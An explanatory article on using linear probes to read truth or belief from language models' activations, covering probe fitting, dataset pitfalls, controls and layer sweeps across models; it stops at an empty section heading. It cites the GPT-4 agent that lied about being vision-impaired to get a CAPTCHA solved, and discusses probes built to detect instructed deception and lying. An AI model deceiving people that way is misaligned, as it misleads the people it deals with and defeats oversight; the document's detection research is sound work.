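# How Model Size and Layer Depth Affect the Reading of Beliefs with Linear Probes

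## What it means to read a belief from a model's activations

A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a neural network's internal activity to detect some property of its input. With large language models, the property is often truth. Researchers give the model sentences such as "The city of Denver is in Vietnam", record the numbers it computes while processing them, and check whether a weighted sum of those numbers separates the true sentences from the false ones. If it does, people often say that the probe has read what the model believes.

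Reading beliefs from activations is useful because a model's output can differ from its beliefs. *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) cites a case from OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4. A GPT-4 agent told a person that it was a vision-impaired human so that the person would solve a CAPTCHA for it, but it had written in its private notes that it should not reveal that it was a robot. The notes exposed the lie in this case, and a probe ought to detect one even when there are no notes.

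### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks, and turns each token into a list of numbers. The lists then pass through a stack of layers. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) describes the two steps in each layer of a transformer, the design behind most current language models. An attention step copies information from earlier tokens to later ones, and then a small neural network transforms each token's list separately. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's list into probabilities for the next token, so "New Orleans is in" should give "Louisiana" a high probability. Information never flows from later tokens to earlier ones, so in "Paris is in France" the numbers at "Paris" can't depend on "France", and the truth of the sentence can show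 up only at its last word or later.

A layer adds to what it receives and does not replace it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running total the residual stream. Each layer takes a linear projection of the current total as its input and adds its result back in. If h₀ is the token's initial list and uₖ is what layer k adds, then after layer ℓ the stream holds

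h_ℓ = h₀ + u₁ + u₂ + … + u_ℓ

An activation is the list of numbers a model holds for one token at one layer. It has hundreds of entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. Each layer adds its output to the list, and that contribution stays until a later layer cancels it. A property the model computes early may therefore stay readable through many layers, or it may disappear.

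Raw layer numbers are hard to compare across models because models differ in their number of layers. Layer 16 is halfway through Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers, but only a third of the way through Qwen2.5-14B, which has 48. Researchers therefore use relative depth, the layer's number divided by the total number of layers, which is 0.50 in the first case and 0.33 in the second. Conventions vary slightly. *The Confidence Manifold* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) counts from zero, which makes layer 16 of Llama-3.1-8B the seventeenth layer and puts its relative depth at 0.53. In a model with twelve layers, counting this way shifts every figure by 0.08.

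### A probe with two inputs

A linear probe computes

score = w·h + b

where h is the activation, w is a list of weights of the same length, and b is a constant. The product w·h means multiplying each entry of h by its weight and adding up the results. A score above zero counts as "true", a score below zero as "false". Seen geometrically, w is a direction in the space of activations and the score tells how far along it an activation lies. When true and false statements separate along w, it is a truth direction.

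Suppose that activations had only two entries, and that six statements gave the following made-up values.

| Statement | Activation h | 2h₁ − h₂ − 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| true | (2, 1) | 1.5 |
| true | (3, 3) | 1.5 |
| true | (4, 2) | 4.5 |
| false | (1, 2) | −1.5 |
| false | (2, 4) | −1.5 |
| false | (0, 3) | −4.5 |

The weighted sum separates the two groups, although neither entry does so by itself, because a first entry of 2 occurs in both groups and so does a second entry of 3. One easy way to find the weights is to subtract the average false activation, (1, 3), from the average true one, (3, 2), which gives w = (2, −1). The point midway between the averages has a weighted sum of 1.5, so b = −1.5 puts the threshold there.

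The only test of a linear probe is how it does on activations it was not trained on, because high accuracy on its training data proves little. A straight line can separate any three points that are not all on one line, however they are labeled, and in 4,096 dimensions a linear probe can generally do the same for 4,097 points.

Suppose the probe scores six new statements, giving the three true ones 4, 2 and −1 and the three false ones 1, −2 and −3. With the threshold at zero, it classifies four of the six correctly. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, depends only on how the scores are ranked, not on the threshold. It is the chance that a random true statement scores above a random false one. The true statement scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs (the exception is −1 against 1), so AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. Guessing gives 0.5. If all six scores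 rose by 5, the probe would label every statement true and its accuracy would fall to one half, but AUROC would not change.

Probe error is 1 minus AUROC, in this case 0.11. When AUROC is close to 1, probe error shows improvements more clearly, since a rise in AUROC from 0.98 to 0.99 halves the error. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) uses probe error to relate the quality of a probe to the size of the model.

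### One probe per layer

Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, introduced the practice of fitting a separate linear probe at every layer. They compared the probes to thermometers that take readings at many places in a body without disturbing it. They probed image classifiers, including ResNet-50, which has 16 blocks and sorts photographs into 1,000 categories. A probe on its input misclassified 99 percent of the test images, compared with 94 percent after the first block, 77 percent after the eighth, and 31 percent after the last. The error rate fell steadily with depth, except for one rise of a single percentage point.

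A rise in readability from one layer to the next need not reflect anything the network has learned. In a small network for recognizing handwritten digits, probes on layers with random, untrained weights cut the test error from 8 to 2 percent.

The steady decline looks odd in terms of information theory, because each layer is a function of the one before and, by the data processing inequality, cannot add information about the label. The input must therefore contain at least as much information about the label as the last layer does. Alain and Bengio illustrated the point by comparing a photograph of a lion with a hexadecimal dump of the image file. The dump contains more information, but a person could recognize the lion quickly only from the photograph.

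### Present, readable, used

Information is present in an activation if some function, however complicated, could recover it. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, give the example of intercepted messages in cipher, which contain the enemy's plans in full and are useless to a reader who cannot break the cipher. They define usable information relative to a family V of permitted predictors:

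I_V(h → y) = H_V(y) − H_V(y | h)

Here y is the label, H_V(y) is the lowest average log loss that any predictor in V achieves without h as input, and H_V(y | h) is the lowest with h as input. The difference between them is Shannon's mutual information if V contains every function, and is close to what a linear probe measures if V contains only linear predictors. When V is restricted, the data processing inequality no longer holds, so computation can create usable information.

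A later layer can make information readable by a linear probe without adding new information. Suppose, as an invented example, that an activation has two entries, h₁ and h₂, each 0 or 1, and that a statement is true exactly when they match. The two entries determine whether the statement is true, but a linear probe cannot read this from them because no straight line separates (0, 0) and (1, 1) from (0, 1) and (1, 0). If the next layer keeps both entries and adds a third, h₃, equal to their product, then the score 2h₃ − h₁ − h₂ + 0.5 is 0.5 for every true statement and −0.5 for every false one, so a linear probe can tell them apart.

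The main reason to use linear probes is that a more flexible probe could have done the multiplication itself. A powerful enough classifier could work out from the encoded words whether Denver is in Vietnam, and its success would reveal nothing about the model. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this problem on ELMo, an early language model. They trained probes to name each word's part of speech, and then to reproduce a random label assigned to each word, which a probe can do only by memorising. On parts of speech, a linear probe scored 97.2 percent and a small neural network 97.3. On random labels, the linear probe scored 71.2 percent and the neural network 92.8. The linear probe memorised less, but still a lot, and memorisation also affects comparisons between layers. The linear probe did better on parts of speech with ELMo's first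 layer than with its second, 97.2 percent to 96.6, but the gap between its scores on real and random labels was wider on the second layer, 31.4 points against 26.0.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) rejects the restriction to linear probes, arguing that the natural aim of probing is to estimate mutual information and that one should always use the best probe available. This is right if the question is whether the information is present. But it would leave little to learn from comparing layers, since no layer can hold more information than the text itself. Linear readability may also matter inside the model, because each layer takes in the residual stream through a linear projection, so the next layer can access in one step what a linear probe can read. A poor result from a linear probe is harder to interpret than a good one, because the information may be absent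 or may be present in a form that no weighted sum picks up.

Even if a probe reads a belief perfectly, the model may not use that information. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, notes that it may be left over from earlier processing. To find out, researchers have to change the activations and measure the effect on the model's output. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) removed linguistic properties from the representations of the language model BERT. They found that how well a probe read a property did not correlate with how much BERT's predictions depended on it. Marks and Tegmark shifted the activations of false statements along a probe's direction and scored the effect from 0 (none) to 1 (the model labels them true as confidently as it does real truths). In LLaMA-2-13B, with probes trained on statements about cities,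 the direction found by logistic regression, a standard fitting method, scored 0.13, while the difference between the average activations of true and false statements scored 0.77. The two were about equally accurate as classifiers.

Recent work finds the gap in other models. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, instructed Gemma-2-9B to answer deceptively and split its activations into thousands of features. Of the 100 features that a truth probe weighted most heavily, 12 were also among the 100 to which the model's answer was most sensitive. Deleting features from this overlap flipped up to 27 percent of the answers, compared with 6 percent for the same number of features that only the probe weighted heavily and 1 percent for random features. Xun (2026), in *Lagged Coupling*, tested six Pythia models, from 160 million to 12 billion parameters, at eight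 stages of training. Probes read the target almost perfectly at every size (AUROC of at least 0.99), but in 43 of 48 combinations of model and stage, pushing the activations along the probe's direction had no more effect than a random push. Each test used a single push at a single layer, the mildest intervention available, so the result does not rule out that the models used the information.

### In what sense a belief

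Some researchers attribute beliefs from behaviour alone. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) follows the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that a system has a belief to the extent that treating it as an agent with that belief predicts what it does. Herrmann and Levinstein think behaviour is weak evidence for language models. Paying a person for accurate forecasts can reveal what the person expects, but a model has no use for money. Researchers can, however, inspect and change a model's internal workings, so Herrmann and Levinstein look for an internal representation of truth and set four standards for calling such a representation belief-like.

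Accuracy requires that the probe's readings be mostly true on questions where the model ought to know the answer, since true beliefs are supposed to explain why the model performs well. Accuracy is not enough, because on any list of settled facts the true statements are also the ones that are widely believed and easy to verify online, so the probe may be detecting one of those properties instead. Early truth probes with high scores also failed on sentences containing "not". Coherence requires that a statement and its negation get opposite readings, that paraphrases get the same reading, and that the method also work on combinations such as "Paris is in France and Proust was a French author". Uniformity requires that the same representation, read in the same way, work across subjects, from cities to the sizes of numbers. Use requires that the model draw on the representation to produce its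 output, in the way one would expect of a belief.

Each standard can be met to a greater or lesser degree, and a probe's result usually bears on only one of them. A high AUROC on new statements of the same kind is evidence of accuracy. Transfer to another kind of statement bears on uniformity, and only an intervention bears on use. A working definition for probing research is therefore that a belief is what a model internally represents as true, whatever it says, and a probe gives stronger or weaker evidence of it. A belief also depends on context. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* points out that changing the prompt easily changes what a model seems to believe, and that models readily treat a description of a situation as an invitation to role-play.

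If we hold the type of probe and the set of statements fixed, we can compute a readability score for every layer of every model. Alain and Bengio's curve suggests that a belief is easiest to read at the last layer, but this may not hold for language models. Their networks were trained to make those categories linearly separable at the end, whereas the end of a language model serves to predict the next token. Beliefs may be easier to read in larger models, which know more facts and have longer activations with more room to represent them. But longer activations also give the probe more weights to fit from the same number of labelled statements, which may make reading harder.

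## Building the statements and fitting the probe

Comparing layers or models is only meaningful if the probe measures the same thing in each, and much of what it measures depends on choices researchers make before fitting it. Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, built one of the first truth probes for large language models and a set of 6,084 statements that others have reused. The statements for five of the six topics came from tables. For example, they used hydrogen's row to write "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 1", and took a number from another element's row to write the false version, "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 34". For the sixth topic, scientific facts, they asked ChatGPT for well-known facts and their opposites, and removed 48 that human annotators questioned.

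They trained a classifier on the activations for five topics and tested it on the sixth, so that it could not succeed by memorising which cities lie in which countries. Its average accuracy at the best of the five layers tested was 71 percent on OPT-6.7b and 83 percent on Llama-2-7b. The same classifier scored 54 percent on sentence representations from BERT, so the wording alone revealed little about whether a statement was true. The classifier was a small neural network with three hidden layers, not a linear probe, but the problems that followed affect linear probes too.

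### Statements

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, repeated the experiment on LLaMA 30B, which has 60 layers. They then negated some of the statements, for example changing "The earth orbits the sun" to "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". They first tested probes trained on almost no negated statements, and then probes whose training data included negated statements about the other topic. The table gives accuracy in percent.

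| Topic and layer | Original statements | Negated, without negations in training | Negated, with negations in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts, 60 | 82.6 | 40.8 | 52.6 |
| Facts, 56 | 82.1 | 37.3 | 56.8 |
| Facts, 52 | 81.0 | 37.3 | 60.1 |
| Companies, 60 | 72.2 | 55.5 | 56.7 |
| Companies, 56 | 76.6 | 46.0 | 62.9 |
| Companies, 52 | 74.2 | 43.1 | 59.6 |

About half of the negated statements were true, so five of the six results without negations in training are worse than guessing. A probe that ignored "not" would give a statement and its negation the same label and score about 18 percent on the negated facts. The actual scores were 37 to 41 percent, so "not" changed some readings, but not enough of them. The probes in the last column had trained on the affirmative version of every test statement and still did little better than chance. Levinstein and Herrmann looked only at the last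 part of the network, so it is unknown whether earlier layers would have done better.

Such a probe could be detecting how closely two terms are associated. "Beijing" and "China" are closely associated both in "Beijing is in China", which is true, and in "Beijing is not in China", which is false. The probe could also be detecting how likely the text is. Marks and Tegmark measured the correlation between the truth of statements and the log probability that LLaMA-2-70B assigned them. It was 0.85 for statements about cities but −0.63 for their negations, and 0.95 and −0.89 for translations of Spanish words and their negations. After "The city of Paris is not in", for example, the model assigns "France" a higher probability than any other country.

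They trained probes for likelihood on nonfactual text that ended in either the most likely next token or the hundredth most likely. These probes classified the Spanish translations accurately but did worse than chance on some datasets where likely text tends to be false. Likelihood also depends on length and word choice. In Azaria and Mitchell's examples, OPT-6.7b assigned "The Earth is flat" about 18,000 times the probability of "The world is round and rotates".

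Training on both statements and their negations removes much of the problem. Close association then goes with truth in half of the data and with falsehood in the other half, so it no longer helps to predict the label. Marks and Tegmark found that adding negated city statements improved transfer, mainly to other negated statements. Combining "x is larger than y" with "x is smaller than y" also helped, although neither contains "not". *Truth is Universal*, which addresses the negation failure, describes a classifier that reaches 94 percent accuracy on simple true and false statements. The failure therefore seems to have come largely from how people trained the early probes.

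Single words can also reveal the label. Suppose a dataset takes its true statements from a list of large cities and its false answers from a list of all countries. "China" will then occur mostly in true statements and "Luxembourg" mostly in false ones. A bag-of-words classifier, which gives each word a weight and ignores word order, can detect this problem. If it predicts the labels well, a probe could too, by reading from the activations which words the statement contains, so a high probe score would not be evidence that it reads belief. The test takes minutes and needs no activations, so it should come before fitting any probe. In *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, Wu and Wei found that many public safety datasets fail this test.

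They avoid the problem with minimal pairs, in which the false answer is a true answer for someone else. "Bruce Darnell served in United States Army" is true, and the false version replaces the last words with "United States Marine Corps". To see why this helps, take four statements:

- true: "Paris is in France", "Cairo is in Egypt"
- false: "Paris is in Egypt", "Cairo is in France"

A bag-of-words classifier scores a statement by adding up the weights of its words. Together, the two true statements contain the same words as the two false ones, so the two pairs have equal total scores whatever the weights. The classifier therefore cannot put both true statements above the threshold and both false ones below it. Classifying all four correctly requires information about which city is paired with which country.

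A dataset can pass the bag-of-words test and still need negated statements, because words like "Paris" and "France" remain closely associated.

### Labels

A probe is trained on labels that record whether each statement is true, not whether the model believes it. If the model has a false belief and the probe reads it correctly, the result counts as an error. On OPT-6.7b, Azaria and Mitchell's classifier reached 81 percent accuracy on statements about cities but 62 percent on statements about chemical elements at the same layer. They suspect that the model's training data contained less about elements. If so, the lower score partly reflects gaps in the model's knowledge.

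Labels can also be wrong or debatable. Azaria and Mitchell had three people check 245 statements generated by OPT-6.7b. All three marked "Lima gets an average of 1 hour of sunshine per day" as false, but it is true in winter. If researchers leave out everything debatable, most of what remains is common knowledge, where the true statements are also the widely believed ones.

Role-play makes it unclear whether a label should follow the facts or the character's beliefs. Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, collected 8,916 responses from three models playing characters who reject established facts, such as a conspiracy theorist. They tested eight existing probes, and many failed, particularly at telling correct answers from incorrect ones given under the same persona. If false answers come with one prompt and true answers with another, a probe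 can score well by recognising the prompt alone.

Some researchers deliberately use the prompt as the label. In *Building Better Deception Probes Using Targeted Instruction Pairs*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) put the same factual statement after an instruction to be honest and after an instruction to be deceptive, then trained probes on Gemma-2-9B to tell which instruction preceded it. Because the statement is the same in both cases, its truth cannot help the probe tell them apart. Such a probe is meant to detect an intention to deceive, not a belief about the statement.

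They trained 2,000 of these probes with different settings and tested them on other deception datasets. The wording of the two instructions accounted for 70.6 percent of the variance in AUROC, the layer for 2.7 percent, and the training statements for 2.5 percent. These shares depend on how widely each setting varied, and the probes covered only three layers (20, 25 and 31), so the small share for layer does not mean that depth hardly matters. With the standard instructions, AUROC was 0.984 on one dataset but 0.374 on another, which tests whether models contradict known facts under pressure. Replacing them with instructions about dishonesty under pressure raised AUROC on the second dataset to 0.697.

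### Token position

A model's activations cannot reflect whether a statement is true before its last word, so most truth probes read the activations at that word or at the full stop. Marks and Tegmark used activation patching to choose between positions. They ran LLaMA-2-13B on a prompt ending in "The city of Chicago is in Canada. This statement is:", and again with "Toronto" in place of "Chicago". They then copied single activations from the Toronto run into the Chicago run and measured how far the answer moved towards "TRUE".

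Three groups of activations had a strong effect: those over the name of the city, those over the end of the statement and its full stop, and those at the end of the prompt, where the model was about to answer. Activations over the name cannot yet represent whether the whole statement is true, and those at the end of the prompt already encode the model's answer, so Marks and Tegmark probed the full stop. At the last word, the largest differences between activations sometimes reflected the word itself, so all statements ending in "China" formed a cluster whether or not they were true. Levinstein and Herrmann tried both positions in a preliminary test and saw little difference. Marks and Tegmark add that the largest LLaMA model stores information at the full stop less consistently, so probing the same position in every model may favour some sizes over others.

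Probes for lies allow more choice in which tokens to read. Natarajan and colleagues average over the answer but leave out its last five tokens, so the probe reads only a fragment such as "The blue whale is the…", which is not yet true or false. The choice of tokens explained only 0.6 percent of the variance in their study, which is unsurprising because the label comes from an instruction given before the answer. This result is weak evidence about statements whose truth depends on the last word.

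In *Did you lie?*, Cooney (2026) trains a probe that reads the model's "yes" or "no" to a follow-up question asking whether its previous answer was a lie. The training examples include lies that the model then admits and others that it denies. An honest answer and a denied lie both end in "no", so the probe must use more than that word to tell them apart. *Telling FIBS* (2026) compares this method with linear probes that read the last token of the original answer, but the methods also use different training data, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of position.

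### Fitting the weights

Logistic regression, the most common way of fitting a linear probe, turns the score into a probability:

p = σ(w·h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Logistic regression chooses w and b to minimize the average log loss, which is −log p for a true statement and −log(1 − p) for a false one. This is a sensible way to separate true statements from false ones, but the direction that separates them best may not be the one along which the model represents truth.

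Marks and Tegmark propose an alternative that involves no optimisation, the mass-mean probe. To derive it, suppose that an activation is the sum of a few parts:

h = c + t·θ_t + f·θ_f + noise

Here c is a constant, t is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and θ_t is the truth direction. The number f measures some other feature, such as how famous the subject is, and θ_f is the direction of that feature. Write μ⁺ and μ⁻ for the average activations of true and false statements, and f⁺ and f⁻ for the average values of f in the two classes. The constant cancels when we subtract one average from the other, and so does the noise if there are enough statements:

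μ⁺ − μ⁻ = 2θ_t + (f⁺ − f⁻)·θ_f

If the other feature is equally common among true and false statements, the last term is zero and only the truth direction remains. The mass-mean probe therefore uses θ_mm = μ⁺ − μ⁻ as its weights. But if famous subjects occur more often in true statements, the direction tilts towards fame, and more data of the same kind will not correct it.

Logistic regression can miss the truth direction even when the dataset is balanced. In a two-dimensional example, truth points along (1, 0) and fame along (1, 1). If f takes the values −3, 0 and 3 in each class and there is no noise, the true statements lie at (−2, −3), (1, 0) and (4, 3), and the false ones at (−4, −3), (−1, 0) and (2, 3). The two classes form parallel diagonal rows, with the true row two units to the right of the false one.

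When a straight line can separate the classes, logistic regression without a penalty on large weights tends towards the line in the middle of the widest gap. Here the widest gap between the rows runs diagonally, which gives weights proportional to (1, −1). The score h₁ − h₂ is 1 for every true statement and −1 for every false one, so the probe makes no errors, but it points 45 degrees away from the truth direction. The class averages are (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and their difference, (2, 0), points along the truth direction. This difference makes a worse classifier, though, because with a threshold at zero it gets (−2, −3) and (2, 3) wrong.

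The difference matters when researchers try to change a belief. Adding (2, 0) to the false statement at (−1, 0) moves it to (1, 0), which is a true statement of equal fame. Adding (1, −1) moves it to (0, −1), which is in line with the true row but also changes its fame from 0 to −1. This may be why mass-mean directions had much more effect than logistic regression in Marks and Tegmark's interventions on LLaMA-2-13B.

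For new statements of the same kind as the training data, the mass-mean probe can recover the lost accuracy with a correction:

p = σ(θ_mm · Σ⁻¹h)

Σ is the covariance matrix, which describes how the entries of the activations vary together within each class. In the example, adding independent noise with variance s to each entry would make the corrected weights proportional to (6 + s, −6), which is close to the logistic regression direction when s is small. Marks and Tegmark omit the correction when they test transfer because the activations may have a different covariance in another dataset.

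The threshold may not transfer either. On the 245 statements that OPT-6.7b had written, Azaria and Mitchell's classifier reached an AUROC of 0.76 at layer 28, but its accuracy was only 64 percent because it labeled too many statements as true. When they used 30 percent of the statements to choose a new threshold, it averaged 0.88 instead of 0.5, and accuracy on the rest rose to 71 percent.

### Finding a direction without labels

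Labels are available only where people already know the answer, whereas the hope is to use probes where they do not. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, therefore introduced contrast-consistent search (CCS), which uses only the fact that a statement and its negation cannot both be true. For each question, they give the model one text that answers "yes" and one that answers "no". From each group of activations they subtract that group's average, so that the words "yes" and "no" do not themselves separate the groups. A linear probe followed by σ then gives each text a probability of being true, p⁺ for "yes" and p⁻ for "no". Training minimises

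L = average over questions of [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + [min(p⁺, p⁻)]²

The first term is small when the probabilities add up to 1. The second is small when at least one probability is near zero, which rules out answering 0.5 to everything. For example, probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0 + 0.25 = 0.25. After training, the probability of "yes" is the average of p⁺ and 1 − p⁻. The loss stays the same if true and false are swapped, so it doesn't determine which end of the direction means "true". Burns and colleagues evaluated both possibilities and kept the more accurate one.

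Across ten datasets and five models, CCS averaged 71.2 percent accuracy, compared with 67.2 percent for the models' own answers and 83.7 percent for logistic regression trained with labels. Adding wrongly answered questions to the start of the prompt lowered the accuracy of UnifiedQA's own answers from 80.4 to 70.9 percent, but CCS stayed at about 83 percent. CCS did less well on GPT-J, with 62 percent accuracy. GPT-J was the only model tested that has the decoder-only design most current language models share.

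Levinstein and Herrmann tried CCS on LLaMA 30B with simple statements and their negations. The loss was close to zero, but accuracy was only 50 to 57 percent. At the last layer, the average probability was 0.97 for statements without "not" and 0.04 for statements with it, so the probe had learned to detect the word. This probe had a hidden layer and could use differences that remain after subtracting the averages, but Levinstein and Herrmann report similar results for the other variants they tried.

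Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the loss cannot single out truth. It is zero whenever p⁺ is 1 and p⁻ is 0 for questions with some yes-or-no feature, such as an even number of letters, and the reverse for questions without it. This is because the two probabilities add up to 1 and one of them is zero. The proof does not show that a linear probe can express every such feature or that training would find it, but in their experiments some probes did learn features other than truth. They added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about film reviews and ran CCS on Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. The probes' accuracy at telling whether a review was positive fell to 50 percent, and many of them identified the added word perfectly. When the prompts instead included the opinion of a character called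 Alice, the probes predicted her opinion.

### Controls

Hewitt and Liang call their test with random labels a control task. Each word keeps its random label wherever it occurs, so a probe that has memorised each word's label also succeeds on new sentences. They define selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

Selectivity also helps in choosing the probe. In one experiment, cutting a neural-network probe's hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised its selectivity from 4.5 to 16.6 points, while accuracy on parts of speech barely changed. Training on fewer sentences had a similar effect. Dropout, a popular way to limit a network by randomly switching off some of its inputs during training, did not reliably help. For truth probes about cities, one could give each country a random label that stays the same across statements. If a probe predicts these labels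 well for new cities, it can detect the country's name, and its score on truth needs to be compared with its score on the random labels.

Azaria and Mitchell ran a simpler check by shuffling the labels of their training statements. Their classifier fitted 62.5 percent of the shuffled labels, compared with 86.4 percent of the real ones. This shows that it could not memorise every label, but the check does not show whether the pattern the classifier found was truth.

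Another control is to check the probe for coherence. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024) does this by placing affirmed or negated premises before a statement and testing whether the probe's reading responds sensibly. If a supporting premise and its negation have the same effect, the probe is probably reacting to shared words.

Making choices after seeing the test results can also inflate a probe's scores. Levinstein and Herrmann kept the most accurate of ten probes for each dataset and layer, so their scores on the original statements are somewhat optimistic. Trying every layer and reporting the best has the same effect. Researchers can avoid this by using a separate set of statements to choose the layer, the threshold and the random start.

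### A checklist of faults

| Fault | How it shows in the results |
|---|---|
| Single words give the label away | A bag-of-words classifier does well, and the probe comes close to an AUROC of 1 with a few dozen labels |
| The probe reads association or likelihood | Accuracy falls below 50 percent on negated statements |
| The training statements are too alike | New statements of the same kind score almost perfectly, and other kinds score much lower |
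| The label follows the prompt | Scores change with the prompt when the answer stays the same, and true and false answers under one prompt score alike |
| The model does not know the facts | Accuracy is low on obscure topics, and the model also answers direct questions about them badly |
| The probe reads an unsuitable token | Activations cluster by the last word, and the score changes sharply one token later |
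| The threshold does not transfer | AUROC is good, but nearly all statements get the same label |
| The probe memorises | Accuracy is also high on a control task or on shuffled training labels |
| The weights miss the feature's own direction | The probe classifies well, but pushing activations along its weights does little, while a mass-mean push works |
| A method without labels finds another feature | The loss is near zero with accuracy near 50 percent, or different random starts give different classifiers |
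| Researchers chose the layer or probe on the test set | The score drops on fresh statements, and a different layer comes out best |

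## Finding the layer where truth is easiest to read

After choosing the statements and the type of probe, researchers have to decide which layer to read. They usually run a layer sweep, fitting a separate probe at every layer, as Alain and Bengio did for image classifiers, and comparing the scores.

### Running a sweep

For a model with L layers, the procedure has five steps.

1. Run each statement through the model once and save the activation at the chosen token after every layer. With the initial list h₀, that makes L + 1 activations per statement.
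2. Divide the statements into, say, five parts, and keep all answers to the same question in the same part, so that the probe never meets a test question in training.
3. Set one part aside. Within the other four, fit a probe at each layer on some of the statements and score it on the rest.
4. Pick the layer with the best score, refit its probe on all four parts, and score it once on the part set aside.
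5. Repeat with each of the other parts set aside, and average the five final scores.

Statisticians call this nested cross-validation. It avoids the inflated score that comes from reporting the best of many layers. Suppose 32 layers all have a true AUROC of 0.90, and each measurement has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.02. The best measured score will average about 0.94. With only 12 layers it will average about 0.93, so a deeper model will tend to score higher even if none of its layers represents truth any better.

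The bias is smaller in practice because errors are far from independent across layers. Neighbouring layers hold similar activations, and all layers are tested on the same statements. In *Character Information in Language Models* (2026), which studies what models represent about the characters in words, reporting the peak layer inflated accuracy by 0.001 to 0.019, depending on the task. The study probes twelve evenly spaced layers in every model, whereas its preliminary runs used every fourth layer, which gave deeper models more chances at a high score. Cho and colleagues checked two models with nested cross-validation and found differences of 0.005 for Qwen2-7B and 0.026, in the opposite direction, for GPT-2-Large. Careless selection therefore has little effect on the score, but the identity of the best layer is much less stable.

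### Eleven models on TruthfulQA

Cho and colleagues ran the widest of the recent sweeps, covering eleven models from five families. They used TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, each with correct and incorrect answers. They gave each model a question together with one of the dataset's answers and read the activation at the last token. A probe given only the length of the answer reached an AUROC of 0.54, so length does not explain the results below.

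| Model | Parameters | Layers | Relative depth of best layer | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 124M | 12 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| GPT-2-Medium | 355M | 24 | 1.00 | 0.84 |
| GPT-2-Large | 774M | 36 | 1.00 | 0.84 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1B | 16 | 0.56 | 0.93 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 1.5B | 28 | 0.61 | 0.91 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 2B | 26 | 0.62 | 0.93 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 3B | 28 | 0.46 | 0.97 |
| Qwen2-7B | 7B | 28 | 0.75 | 0.94 |
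| Mistral-7B | 7B | 32 | 0.75 | 0.92 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8B | 32 | 0.53 | 0.92 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 14B | 48 | 0.69 | 0.95 |

They then tested how many dimensions of the activation the probe needs. Partial least squares finds, one at a time, the directions along which activations vary most closely with the label, so a probe can be limited to the first few. Every model's probe did best with 2 to 8 directions and got worse with more. GPT-2's score fell from 0.76 with three directions to 0.62 with 32, while Qwen2.5-14B's fell only from 0.95 to 0.94. The extra directions contain little information about truth, and with a limited number of labels the probe fits their noise. However, as far as the two experiments are comparable, the probes in the table, which could use all dimensions, beat the best small subspace by 0.02 to 0.07 in nine of the eleven models. A few dimensions therefore seem to hold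 most of the signal, but not all of it.

Inside the subspace, a very simple rule works about as well as a trained probe: call an answer correct if its activation lies closer to the average correct activation μ⁺ than to the average incorrect one μ⁻. This rule is itself a linear probe, because the difference between the squared distances is

‖h − μ⁻‖² − ‖h − μ⁺‖² = 2(μ⁺ − μ⁻)·h + ‖μ⁻‖² − ‖μ⁺‖²

and its weights point along the mass-mean direction. Across nine models it stayed within 0.02 of logistic regression. On GPT-2 it reached 0.69 with 25 labelled examples and 0.76 with 100. Averages are cheap to estimate, which makes the rule attractive when labels are scarce.

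Cho and colleagues also tested whether the models use the direction. In Qwen2-7B, 56 percent of answers to held-out questions were wrong. Pushing the activations one way along the probe's direction at the best layer lowered this to 52 percent, and pushing them the other way raised it to 61 percent. Random directions changed it by less than one point. Five more models showed similar effects, which ranged from 2.8 to 10 points across all six. The direction affects the answers, but effects of this size leave most of them unchanged.

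The transfer results are worse. Probes trained on TruthfulQA averaged 0.39 to 0.66 on three other datasets: science exam questions, common-sense questions, and claims checked against Wikipedia. On a fourth, HaluEval, they scored 0.18 to 0.47, which is below chance, although probes trained on HaluEval reached at least 0.98. The TruthfulQA and HaluEval directions were almost perpendicular, with a cosine of 0.08. TruthfulQA's wrong answers are popular myths, so a probe trained on them may partly detect whether an answer sounds like a myth.

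Training a probe on several datasets at once and testing it on one left out raised the average score from 0.66 to 0.91 for Qwen2-7B and from 0.39 to 0.81 for Mistral-7B, but the average stayed at 0.50 for GPT-2. A direction that several datasets share is a better candidate for a truth direction than the one that scores 0.94 on a single dataset.

Even when a probe works, it may do little better than asking the model. Cho and colleagues asked Qwen2-7B whether each answer was correct and recorded the probability of "Yes". On TruthfulQA, where the model tends to be confidently wrong, asking gave an AUROC of 0.48, against 0.93 for the activations' distance to the two averages. The two methods were close on the other three datasets, and asking did slightly better on common-sense questions, 0.93 to 0.91.

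### Does the best layer move earlier in larger models?

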